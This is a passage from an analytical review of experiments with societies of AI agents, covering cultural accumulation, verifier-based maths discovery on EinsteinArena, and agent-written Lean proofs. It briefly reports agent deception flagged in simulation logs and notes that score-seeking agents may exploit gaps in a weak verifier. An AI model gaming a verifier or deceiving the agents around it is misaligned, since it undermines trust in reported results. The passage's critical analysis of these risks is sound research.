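| Nobody can read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 | 0.60 |
| Each artifact costs 10 energy | – | – | – | 0.60 |
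| No personality traits | – | – | – | 0.68 |

Agents with creative instructions wrote a lot but neglected food, and their populations died out after about one lifetime. Agents that saw more of their past also died out sooner, perhaps because the longer prompts made decisions harder. The researchers conclude that culture accumulates best under the core version's moderate pressure.

### How the AI observer draws the family trees

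That conclusion depends on an observer called the AI Anthropologist, which consists of Claude models that read the logs but can't influence the agents. For each new artifact, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the text, a record of what the creator saw, remembered and reasoned, and a list of earlier artifacts. It identifies which earlier artifacts the new one reuses, extends, modifies or was inspired by, and gives each link a confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers keep links with a confidence of at least 0.7 and find the longest chain they form.

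Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately compared each artifact with all earlier ones in the run and rated its novelty from 0 to 5. Most artifacts scored 0. Only 0.21 percent scored above 4.2 in the core version, compared with 1.06 percent in the version with plentiful food. The researchers argue that the agents with plentiful food produced novelty without accumulation, because their lines of descent were shorter.

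But the runs with plentiful food were much shorter. Dividing average depth by average run length gives about 24 generations of artifacts per 100 turns in those runs and 10 in the core version. By this rough measure, the well-fed agents built on earlier artifacts faster but had less time to do so.

### One lineage, step by step

The researchers' main example is a line of artifacts about sharing energy. The right-hand column asks what each step contributes.

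| What the agents wrote | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Records of first encounters, with offers to cooperate | Adds facts about who met whom, though offers to cooperate are common in every run |
| Ideas for shared projects, which agents refined | Recombines the offers, and some refinements may only reword them |
| A formal protocol for sharing energy | Adds a rule, if it settles who gives how much and when |
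| A detailed master plan | Mostly recombines the earlier texts |
| Later plans that include food maps | Recombines two lines of artifacts, one of which contains fresh observations of the grid |

The notes are related to one another, but every agent could already give energy on the first turn, so the protocol didn't make sharing possible. It was an improvement only if agents who followed it shared more effectively, for example if fewer of them starved, and the researchers didn't test this.

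Another artifact describes an "Energy Sharing Hub" that readers can activate to transfer 10 energy. The hub can't work because artifacts are only text and have no physical effects, but the observer still gave the artifact 4 out of 5 for novelty.

Other lineages grow without adding much. Late in one run, agents wrote four artifacts within 43 turns, all with the message that agents should pursue their own goals and collaborate freely. If each artifact descends from the one before, the lineage gains three generations with hardly any new ideas.

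### How far to trust the trees

The version with unreadable artifacts is a partial check on the observer. Its agents couldn't read anything on the grid, yet the observer found lines of descent averaging 51 artifacts deep. Some of these links may be real, since agents could remember their own artifacts or describe them to neighbours. Even so, deep lines of descent can appear without any agent reading and improving an earlier text.

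Small errors also matter in long chains. If each link has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, a chain of 175 links is completely right only 17 percent of the time. The researchers report the longest chain they find, and a single false link can join two shorter chains into one long one. They planned to compare the observer with human judges but report no results from that comparison.

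Akkil and colleagues ran such a check on a Gemini model they had used to search their simulation's logs for deception, comparing its findings with records of payments and actions. Of 28 flags in one world, they confirmed 12, rejected 7 and couldn't check the other 9. Some of the statements the model had flagged as lies were true reports of theft. Researchers could test the TerraLingua observer in a similar way by offering it possible ancestors from a different run, since any link it found would then be false.

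The complexity score doesn't depend on the observer. It combines the rarity of an artifact's words, its size after compression, how poorly the older model GPT-2 predicts it, and how deeply its sentences nest. Random letters would score high on the first three. The populations that lasted about one lifetime scored highest, so the highest score can't reflect refinement over many generations.

In TerraLingua, artifacts affected how agents behaved. In one run, an agent left path markers that others later used to find food. Without readable artifacts, agents divided their work less and split into more separate groups, but their populations survived longest. If artifacts had accumulated better ways of staying alive, we would expect populations that could read them to survive longer. The researchers suggest that having less to read made decisions easier. With five runs per version, the difference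 could also be due to chance. The results show that agents reuse and extend texts, but not that the texts become more useful.

### The ratchet study

Zhuang's study, first posted in July 2025, does measure improvement. Its four models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, shared a memory of solutions approved by their peers and trained on it after every 1,024 approvals. A program kept the difficulty of the problems close to what the models could currently manage, and the models also voted for the clearest solutions.

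Averaged over the four models, scores rose by about 23 points on MATH500 (competition problems), 17.5 on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 11 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 3 on AIME 2024 (very hard competition problems). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3 points is less than one extra problem solved. For each model, the best method of training without peers scored 2.9 to 6.5 points lower on average.

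Zhuang then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy on the four tests |
|---|---|
| Models before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| No peer verification | 37.8 |
| No training on stored solutions | 45.5 |
| No preference for clear solutions | 47.8 |
| No shared memory | 49.6 |
| No random problem generator | 52.8 |
| No check against outside problems | 53.3 |
| No adjustment of difficulty | 53.6 |

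Without verification, the models ended up worse than they started, so retention alone is harmful if a group also retains its mistakes. Without training, the gain was 4.0 points instead of 13.3, so about 70 percent of the full gain depended on changing the models' weights.

TerraLingua never changes the models' weights, so its culture exists only in the simulated world, and clearing the grid would return the agents to where they began. In Zhuang's system, much of what the group learns becomes part of the models. TerraLingua traces which texts came from which but doesn't test whether they improved. Zhuang shows that performance improved over successive rounds but doesn't trace whether later solutions built on earlier ones, so some of the gain could come from practice on more problems rather than from refining a shared method.

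### Longer runs and invented codes

Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days each. The agents could use the internet and live news, so the worlds weren't closed loops. They could publish posts, add articles to a constitution and write code for new tools that would give the whole population new abilities.

| Model | Survivors | Public posts | New constitutional articles | New tools |
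|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 249 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 281 | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All four, mixed | 3 | 360 | 15 | 1 |

The five worlds produced 920 posts and 59 articles but only two tools. Agents used those tools nine times, and neither had more than two users. These figures come from one run per world, using cheaper models than the companies' best.

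In the mixed world, agents proposed creating a new member named Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days on a welcome protocol, an act to restore the founding history and a published letter to Lux. An observer tracing how inventions build on earlier ones would probably find a well-developed lineage here.

In a more promising example from the same world, an agent running on Claude analyzed 2,110 logged actions, cited four earlier papers by the world's inhabitants and registered four predictions for later scoring. Better predictions in later papers in this series would be good evidence of accumulation.

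In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness directly, although they studied pairs of agents rather than societies. One agent saw the symptoms of an alien patient, the other knew the treatments, and every character they sent used up a second. Pairs running on strong models invented codes when time was short and they could discuss earlier rounds. In one, "@L12gA" stood for a 29-word instruction.

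The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of the code in use but no explanation of it. Newcomers did better when they had seen more rounds, but some codes were much easier to learn than others. With one GPT-5.4 code, the new pair succeeded in 97 percent of rounds, compared with 85 percent for the original pair. With one Claude Opus 4.7 code, success fell from 94 to 55 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, which never invented a code, could partly learn codes that Claude agents had developed.

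Useful inventions can therefore pass to agents that didn't help make them, and even to agents that couldn't have made them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues regard this as a foundation for cumulative culture. But each code passed to only one newcomer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long series of newcomers would keep improving it.

### Telling accumulation from a growing pile of documents

A society's documents can multiply just as fast, and form equally long chains of descent, whether or not its culture is improving. If it is improving, newcomers should be able to do more with later documents than with earlier ones. To test this, researchers could save the artifacts from a TerraLingua run after 100, 500 and 1,500 turns and give samples of equal length to new populations, while other populations receive none. The new worlds would have food in different places so that old maps wouldn't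 help.

Suppose populations survive 800 turns with no artifacts, 1,000 with the sample from turn 100, and 1,000 with the sample from turn 1,500. The early artifacts would be useful, but 1,400 more turns of writing would not have made the collection more useful. If the later samples instead raised survival to 1,200 and then 1,500 turns, the collection would have become more useful over time.

A series of improvements could still be a set of separate discoveries. Researchers could test whether later improvements depend on earlier ones by restarting many copies of a saved world, with an important early artifact deleted from half of them. If a later improvement then appears much less often in that half, the agents were building on the deleted artifact. An inferred family tree can suggest which artifact to delete, but it can't replace this test.

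The results should also be compared with those of a single agent that has the same total number of turns and keeps its full record. In Liu's games, that agent learned more than the chain did. A society that learns less than the single agent may still be preserving knowledge, but a member working alone for longer would learn more.

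## Groups of agents working on problems with checkable answers

Groups of agents have found previously unknown results on problems whose answers a verifier can check, but it is less clear that the agents needed one another to do so.

### How EinsteinArena works

Bianchi and colleagues opened EinsteinArena on March 19, 2026. Its 15 problems come from earlier work on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. Any agent can download a problem's verifier and the best solutions so far, work offline and submit an answer. An answer takes first place only if it beats the leader by a minimum margin, so that rounding differences don't count as progress. The organizers report that agents had set new records on 11 of the problems by May.

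### From 593 spheres to 604

The best-known record concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the largest known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve later reached 593.

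An arrangement of 594 spheres is either valid or not, which would give agents no sign that they were getting closer. The verifier therefore measures the total overlap. If every sphere has radius 1, two of them overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart, so the score is

*C* = Σ max(0, 2 − *d*ᵢⱼ),

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres *i* and *j*. If two pairs are 1.99 apart and no others overlap, the score is 0.02. A valid arrangement scores 0.

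The agents reached 594 roughly as follows:

1. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early submissions, which still overlapped a lot.
2. Another agent, Gradient, found a different arrangement with a score of 0.156. Several agents then improved it slightly.
3. The agent alpha_omega_agents submitted a third arrangement, which scored 0.0119.
4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and an agent called KawaiiCorgi kept its overall structure and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude.
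5. KawaiiCorgi removed the last of the overlap.

KawaiiCorgi succeeded by minimizing a sum of squares instead of optimizing the official score. Each outer sphere's centre is 2 from the middle, so two spheres touch exactly when the dot product of their centres, *c*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ, is 2 × 2 × cos 60° = 2. The agent minimized the sum of (*c*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ − 2)², presumably over the pairs that were supposed to touch. Standard least-squares methods work well on such a sum, and the error fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

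Even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ makes the arrangement invalid. The agent noticed that most of the dot products were very close to integers, such as −2, 0 and 1. It rounded these to exact integers, which produced an arrangement that a computer could check without rounding error.

The organizers then had agents look for larger arrangements. The same methods worked up to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared a set of 496, so the next step was to keep those and look for new positions for the rest. An agent added 108 spheres to the 496 using coordinates that involve thirds and √2, for a total of 604. Anyone can confirm the result by computing the distances between all 182,106 pairs.

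Open competition between agents therefore produced one of the 11 extra spheres. The other ten came after the organizers stepped in, although finding them depended on the rounding method from the first stage. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the decisive steps in the second stage to a single agent, so that stage may have involved little interaction.

### Who built on whom

Bianchi and colleagues inferred the ancestry of each solution from its similarity to earlier ones. They described every kissing-number submission with 140 numbers, many of which summarize the angles between spheres. They converted the distance *d* between two submissions into a similarity,

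*s* = *e*^(−*d*/*m*),

where *m* is the median distance between submissions. A submission's parent is the most similar earlier one, as long as *s* is at least 0.42 for two submissions by the same agent or 0.48 for different agents.

This test is lenient. A similarity of 0.48 corresponds to a distance of 0.73 times the median, and a late submission will probably have an earlier submission within that distance even if its author never looked at the earlier one. Two agents may also produce similar arrangements because they started from the same published solution.

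Copying is still plausible, since the best solutions are public. Some of the 140 numbers depend on the order in which a submission lists its spheres, and agents working separately would have little reason to choose the same order. Comparing only those numbers would give better evidence of copying.

In about 34 percent of the posts about the kissing number, agents tried to interpret an arrangement as a geometric object, for instance by looking for symmetries or coordinates close to whole numbers. KawaiiCorgi's rounding relied on the same kind of observation. Other posts announced scores, discussed small adjustments or returned to older approaches. GPT-5.5 proposed the categories, and keyword rules assigned posts to them, so the percentages show what agents wrote about. The analysis doesn't test whether a post led to a later improvement.

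A second example concerns a function made of many small steps, which would score 1 if a curve derived from it were perfectly flat. AlphaEvolve and another system, TTT-Discover, had used 50,000 steps. An agent named after the organizers' company, Together AI, doubled that to 100,000. Four other agents refined the result, and one of them, JSAgent, reached 0.962214. ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643. The agents seem to have passed solutions on to one another, but part of the gain may come from using more computing power on the same basic solution.

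### Repairing the verifiers

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores 2 − 10⁻²⁰ as exactly 2. Two spheres that overlap by 10⁻²⁰ would appear to touch, so the verifier could accept an invalid arrangement. After the launch, Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the precision for the kissing number to 80 digits.

The verifier for a problem related to the prime number theorem has a different weakness. A submission must satisfy a condition at every number from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only 10 million random points in a limited range. If the condition fails on one part in 100 million of that range, the verifier will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Agents that search hard for a better score may exploit such gaps without intending to cheat.

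### How large the gains are

The 11 improvements differ enormously in size.

| Change in the best score | Problems |
|---|---|
| 8.0% | Prime number theorem |
| 4.5% | Flat polynomials |
| 1.9% | Kissing number |
| 0.1 to 0.2% | Second and third autocorrelation inequalities, edges and triangles in networks |
| Less than 0.002% | Erdős minimum overlap, first autocorrelation inequality, spreading 50 points over a sphere, packing 21 circles in a rectangle, balancing the distances between 16 points |
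| None | Four other problems |

A change in a late decimal place can come from a new idea or from an agent computing the same arrangement more precisely.

The largest gain, on the prime number problem, is probably not a record in the way the 604 spheres are. Bianchi and colleagues chose this problem partly because people already had substantially better solutions than AI systems did. Their table compares the new score with AlphaEvolve's, but they still count it among 11 results that beat every earlier human or AI solution.

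### Would isolated agents have done as well?

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the largest gains came from interaction, not from one unusually strong run. Their evidence can't establish this because they didn't compare the platform with isolated agents that had the same computing power. A large group makes many attempts, and some would succeed even if the agents shared nothing. If each of 20 isolated agents has a 10 percent chance of setting a record, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent.

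The agents also had help from outside the group. For several problems, they could start from solutions by AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover. People built agents such as JSAgent and alpha_omega_agents, and we don't know whether those people suggested any of the ideas while the agents were working.

On at least one problem, a system outside EinsteinArena has done better than the platform's agents. The agents lowered the best value for the Erdős minimum overlap problem from 0.380876 to 0.380871, and the outside system, SimpleTES, later reached 0.380868.

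One model produced a much larger set of results. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore got results on about 9 percent of them, without a public leaderboard or forum. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

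EinsteinArena's higher success rate, 11 out of 15, may partly reflect that small numerical improvements count as successes on its problems and that many agents could spend weeks on each one. OpenAI's model may also be much stronger than the agents that used EinsteinArena in the spring. The manuscripts show that new mathematics doesn't require a public community of agents, but because of these differences, they don't show that interaction is useless.

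A fair test would run the same agents under three conditions, with the same starting solutions and equal computing power, including what their optimization programs use. In the first, the agents would work alone, and the best solution any of them found would count as the group's result. In the second, they would see one another's solutions, and in the third, they would also have a forum. If sharing solutions improves the results but adding the forum does not, EinsteinArena's value lies in its store of solutions rather than its conversations.

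Connecting agents can also make results worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. These weren't research tasks, and the agents had different users to satisfy. EinsteinArena creates a similar but milder conflict of interest, because an agent that shares a good idea may help a rival take first place.

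### A research record with known ancestry

Agora (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a platform on which agents publish results, hypotheses and failed experiments in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. Each entry links to the earlier entries it extends, so researchers have less need to infer what the agents built on.

In the main test, 13 agents worked for nearly 12 days without a central planner. They had to set the weights of a small language model using 141 existing models, without training it on any text. The score is the number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. Random weights scored 3.39, a trained model of similar size scores about 1.0, and the agents reached 1.899.

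The first scored attempt copied weights directly and did worse than random weights. Half an hour later, the same account used an existing model's predictions to estimate how common each token is, which brought the score to 2.52. Information about which tokens tend to follow which brought it to 1.93 within about six hours. The first 18 scored entries account for about 98 percent of the total improvement, and the other 1,106 improved the score by the remaining 0.03.

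The best solution has 145 entries in its ancestry, from 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 links between them (80 percent) connect different accounts. Zhang and colleagues point out that no single agent assembled it. But if 13 equally productive agents always extended the latest best solution, about 92 percent of the links would connect different accounts. A chain with many authors can therefore arise because agents take turns, even if any one of them could have continued alone. A single account produced the milestones that lowered the score to 2.13, and these made up 85 percent of the total improvement.

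The shared record also drew agents towards the same work. Different accounts posted identical scores 523 times, 76 percent of the time within an hour of each other. On May 2, after seeing that more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar ideas, the researchers added displays that pointed to neglected ones. They also told eight of the agents to look at these displays first.

Within hours, an agent tried a part of the model that the leading solution had left unused, and another agent soon used this idea to improve the best score slightly, from about 1.904 to 1.903. The displays and the new instructions arrived on the same day, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. People had noticed that the agents were stuck, as in the experiments where human direction mattered more than human selection.

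The agents checked 95 of one another's entries, in 165 posts, and none reported a failure. Running the same code on the same hardware always gives the same score, so a successful check doesn't show that the method would work on other text. The agents selected every change using the same 200 texts, and the final improvement was 0.0000003, far smaller than the differences between types of hardware. Some of the late gains may therefore be specific to those texts.

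In 2025, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor introduced AgentRxiv, which lets groups of agents upload finished reports to a shared server, much as scientists post preprints. Bianchi and colleagues say AgentRxiv showed possible improvements on standard tests. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the effect of sharing in Agora would still require a matched comparison.

### Writing computer-checked proofs

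The largest projects that agent teams have completed are in formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A formal proof of an old theorem may contain many steps that nobody has written down before, but the theorem has no H-novelty.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to work on next. Anthropic says the verification is novel, not the mathematics.

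Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to the platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to divide a proof into separate tasks. An agent can prove a theorem assuming that several smaller statements are true. Each statement then becomes a task that any other agent can prove or divide again. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, so once agents have proved all the smaller statements, the original theorem is proved too.

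In one exchange on the platform, agents added information to each other's work. An agent based part of a proof on a false statement. A second agent submitted a disproof, and the first corrected the statement by adding a missing condition. The corrected version completed that part of the proof. Lean could check each step, so the agents didn't have to judge which of them was more persuasive.

A second project at Anthropic used less human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the earlier formalization. The team used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was one seventh as long. The agents had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes.

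The speed doesn't measure the benefit of having more agents, because the second team used a newer model and received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Still, agents can work on many parts of a large proof at the same time, so dividing the work clearly helps to finish it sooner, even if the agents all have the same ideas.

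Chen and colleagues have a similar problem explaining their platform's low cost. On Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines for a textbook, using two subscriptions costing about $400 in total. An earlier project used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. Prove2Me's agents ran on newer models, so the savings may come from the models, the platform or both.

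Formalization can also lead to new mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments.

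The most serious problem affected a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports taking an alternative route. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that this result repaired the gap and that the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon also worked on it. Lean helped by rejecting an argument that people had accepted for decades, which gave the team a new problem to solve.

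Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43 percent of proved statements matched their intended meaning. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the main theorem, its definitions and a few important intermediate statements. Agents can add other statements freely, since a badly worded one is harmless unless it prevents them from proving the main theorem.

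### Why verifiers help even when ideas don't become more varied

A verifier can produce progress from the same variation that would otherwise lead only to drift. Suppose each change to a solution raises or lowers its score by 1, with equal probability. After 100 unfiltered changes, the average score across runs is unchanged, and a typical run ends about 10 points above or below where it started. If a verifier rejects every change that lowers the score, about 50 of the 100 changes are kept and the score rises by about 50.

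Records would keep coming even if no attempt built on an earlier one. Among *n* independent attempts of equal average quality, the expected number that beat all earlier ones is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

If its attempts don't build on earlier work, a group sets on average about 7.5 records in 1,000 attempts and 14.4 in a million, so it needs a thousand times as many attempts to roughly double its number of records.

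In Agora, 232 of the 1,124 scored entries set a new best, whereas independent attempts would have set about eight. The agents were clearly building on earlier results, although a single agent with a good record of its own work could have done the same.

Selection can even narrow the variation, because agents have good reason to start from the leading solution. This works until every small change to that solution fails. The group then needs a very different attempt, which may score badly until an agent refines it. Agora's agents had this problem near 1.90. They could tell from their verifier that they were stuck, but not where to look next.

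Without a verifier, progress depends on how often a judge is right. In the example with changes of 1 point, 100 changes still yield an average gain of 10 points if the judge is right 60 percent of the time. The average gain is zero if the judge is right half the time, and there is an average loss of 10 points if it is right 40 percent of the time. Sternlicht and colleagues found that language models judging the novelty of research ideas sometimes did worse than chance, so using such judges to select ideas could make a group's ideas less original.

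Mistakes that are all in the same direction are harder to remove. If every judge prefers longer proposals, the group will end up with longer proposals no matter how many judges it consults. Mixing models, as in Zhuang's ratchet study, can't remove a preference that all the models share.

Some questions that no program can answer can still be tested in practice. A library could try the stamp card in one branch and an ordinary reminder in another, then count the overdue books. Each test would take weeks, so the library might manage 12 a year, while agents on EinsteinArena can run a verifier as often as they like. If the ideas were independent and equally good on average, only about three of the 12 would set a new record. With so few tests, it matters much more that the agents propose good and varied ideas.
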